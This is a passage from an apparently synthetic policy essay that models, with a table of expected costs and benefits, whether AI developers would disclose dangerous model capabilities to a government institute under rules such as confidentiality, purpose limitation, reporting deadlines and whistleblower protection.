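| Confidentiality agreement | Chance of losing trade secrets falls from 3% to 2%, and of damage to reputation from 6% to 5% | 12 | 2 + 8 + 2.5 = 12.5 | Withhold |
| Testing on the developer's premises | Chance of losing trade secrets falls from 3% to 1.5% | 12 | 1.5 + 8 + 3 = 12.5 | Withhold |
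| Purpose limitation | Chance of export controls falls from 4% to 1.5% | 12 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | Disclose |
| Consent before onward sharing | The developer keeps the finding from the NSA and loses its advice | 10 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Disclose to the institute only |
| Protection from penalties | Nothing, because there is no violation to forgive | 12 | 14 | Withhold |
| Threat intelligence for contributors | The developer receives warnings worth 3 more | 15 | 14 | Disclose |
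| Mandatory reporting | Silence carries a 10% chance of a fine of 50, an expected cost of 5 | 12 | 14 | Disclose, because losing 2 is better than losing 5 |

Export controls account for more than half of the expected harm, so the rules that don't address them each achieve little on their own. The first two might work if combined. If they cut the chance of losing trade secrets to 1 per cent, the total expected harm would be 11.5, just below the benefit.

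The last row is based on a law that covers dangerous abilities as well as incidents. Under a law that covers only incidents, the developer would have nothing to report on October 1, because the model has not yet attacked anything.

When a developer discloses matters as much as whether it does. It could tell the institute on October 31 and still claim to have been open. A ten-day limit like the one for pilots would require the report by October 11, leaving three weeks for testing and repairs. The rule would work best if the protection expired with the deadline, so that a developer that waited would also lose its purpose limitation.

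### Whether protection shields developers too much

Critics can fairly ask why a company that builds a dangerous product should get secrecy and immunity for admitting the danger. A developer could hand over an embarrassing file to stop regulators from using it. Strong confidentiality would also keep customers, legislators and people living near a threatened power station from learning about a risk that affects them.

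Supporters can reply that officials often face a choice between a protected report and no report. Existing schemes also protect the report much more than the conduct it describes. The FAA can use evidence it gathers itself and does not forgive crimes or accidents, the US Environmental Protection Agency recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law, and a British company must still tell the data-protection regulator about a serious breach. An AI scheme could follow them by protecting only findings that developers report promptly, leaving victims' claims intact and publishing a summary once the developer has fixed the weakness. This would not satisfy people who think the public should know before a release, and their objection is reasonable when the company intends to launch the model anyway.

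A harder problem is that a government cannot credibly promise to ignore a grave threat. If a developer reported that its model could design a new pandemic virus, officials who had promised never to use such a report for export controls would face enormous pressure to break that promise, and most people would want them to. The developer can foresee this, so the promise does not reassure it.

During the Second World War, Congress loosened even the Census Bureau's confidentiality protection. It did so in 1942, and the following year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in the Washington area.

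One proposal is to promise developers less, through a law that names the few dangers that override the purpose limitation, requires a senior official to sign each exception, and guarantees the developer several days to propose a repair. Officials could still use all their powers afterwards, but the guaranteed days would have some value to developers after the 90-minute ultimatum to Anthropic. Another proposal is to separate the body that receives disclosures from the one that could act on them. In aviation, NASA receives pilots' safety reports and mails each pilot's name back, so the FAA cannot misuse it. Separation works less well for AI, because an institute that has seen a pandemic risk has to tell someone.

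Neither reply helps much with the worst findings, because a developer that has made one knows it falls under the exception. If the chance of export controls were 50 per cent, their expected cost would be 100, and disclosure would leave the developer 94 worse off (3 + 100 + 3 − 12). The largest European fine in the earlier example was 600. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is only 60, so silence is still cheaper. Disclosure becomes cheaper once that chance passes about 16 per cent. Legal protection for employees who report a hidden danger could raise the chance above that level, because several engineers would normally know about a finding this serious, and the company could not be sure that all of them would keep quiet.
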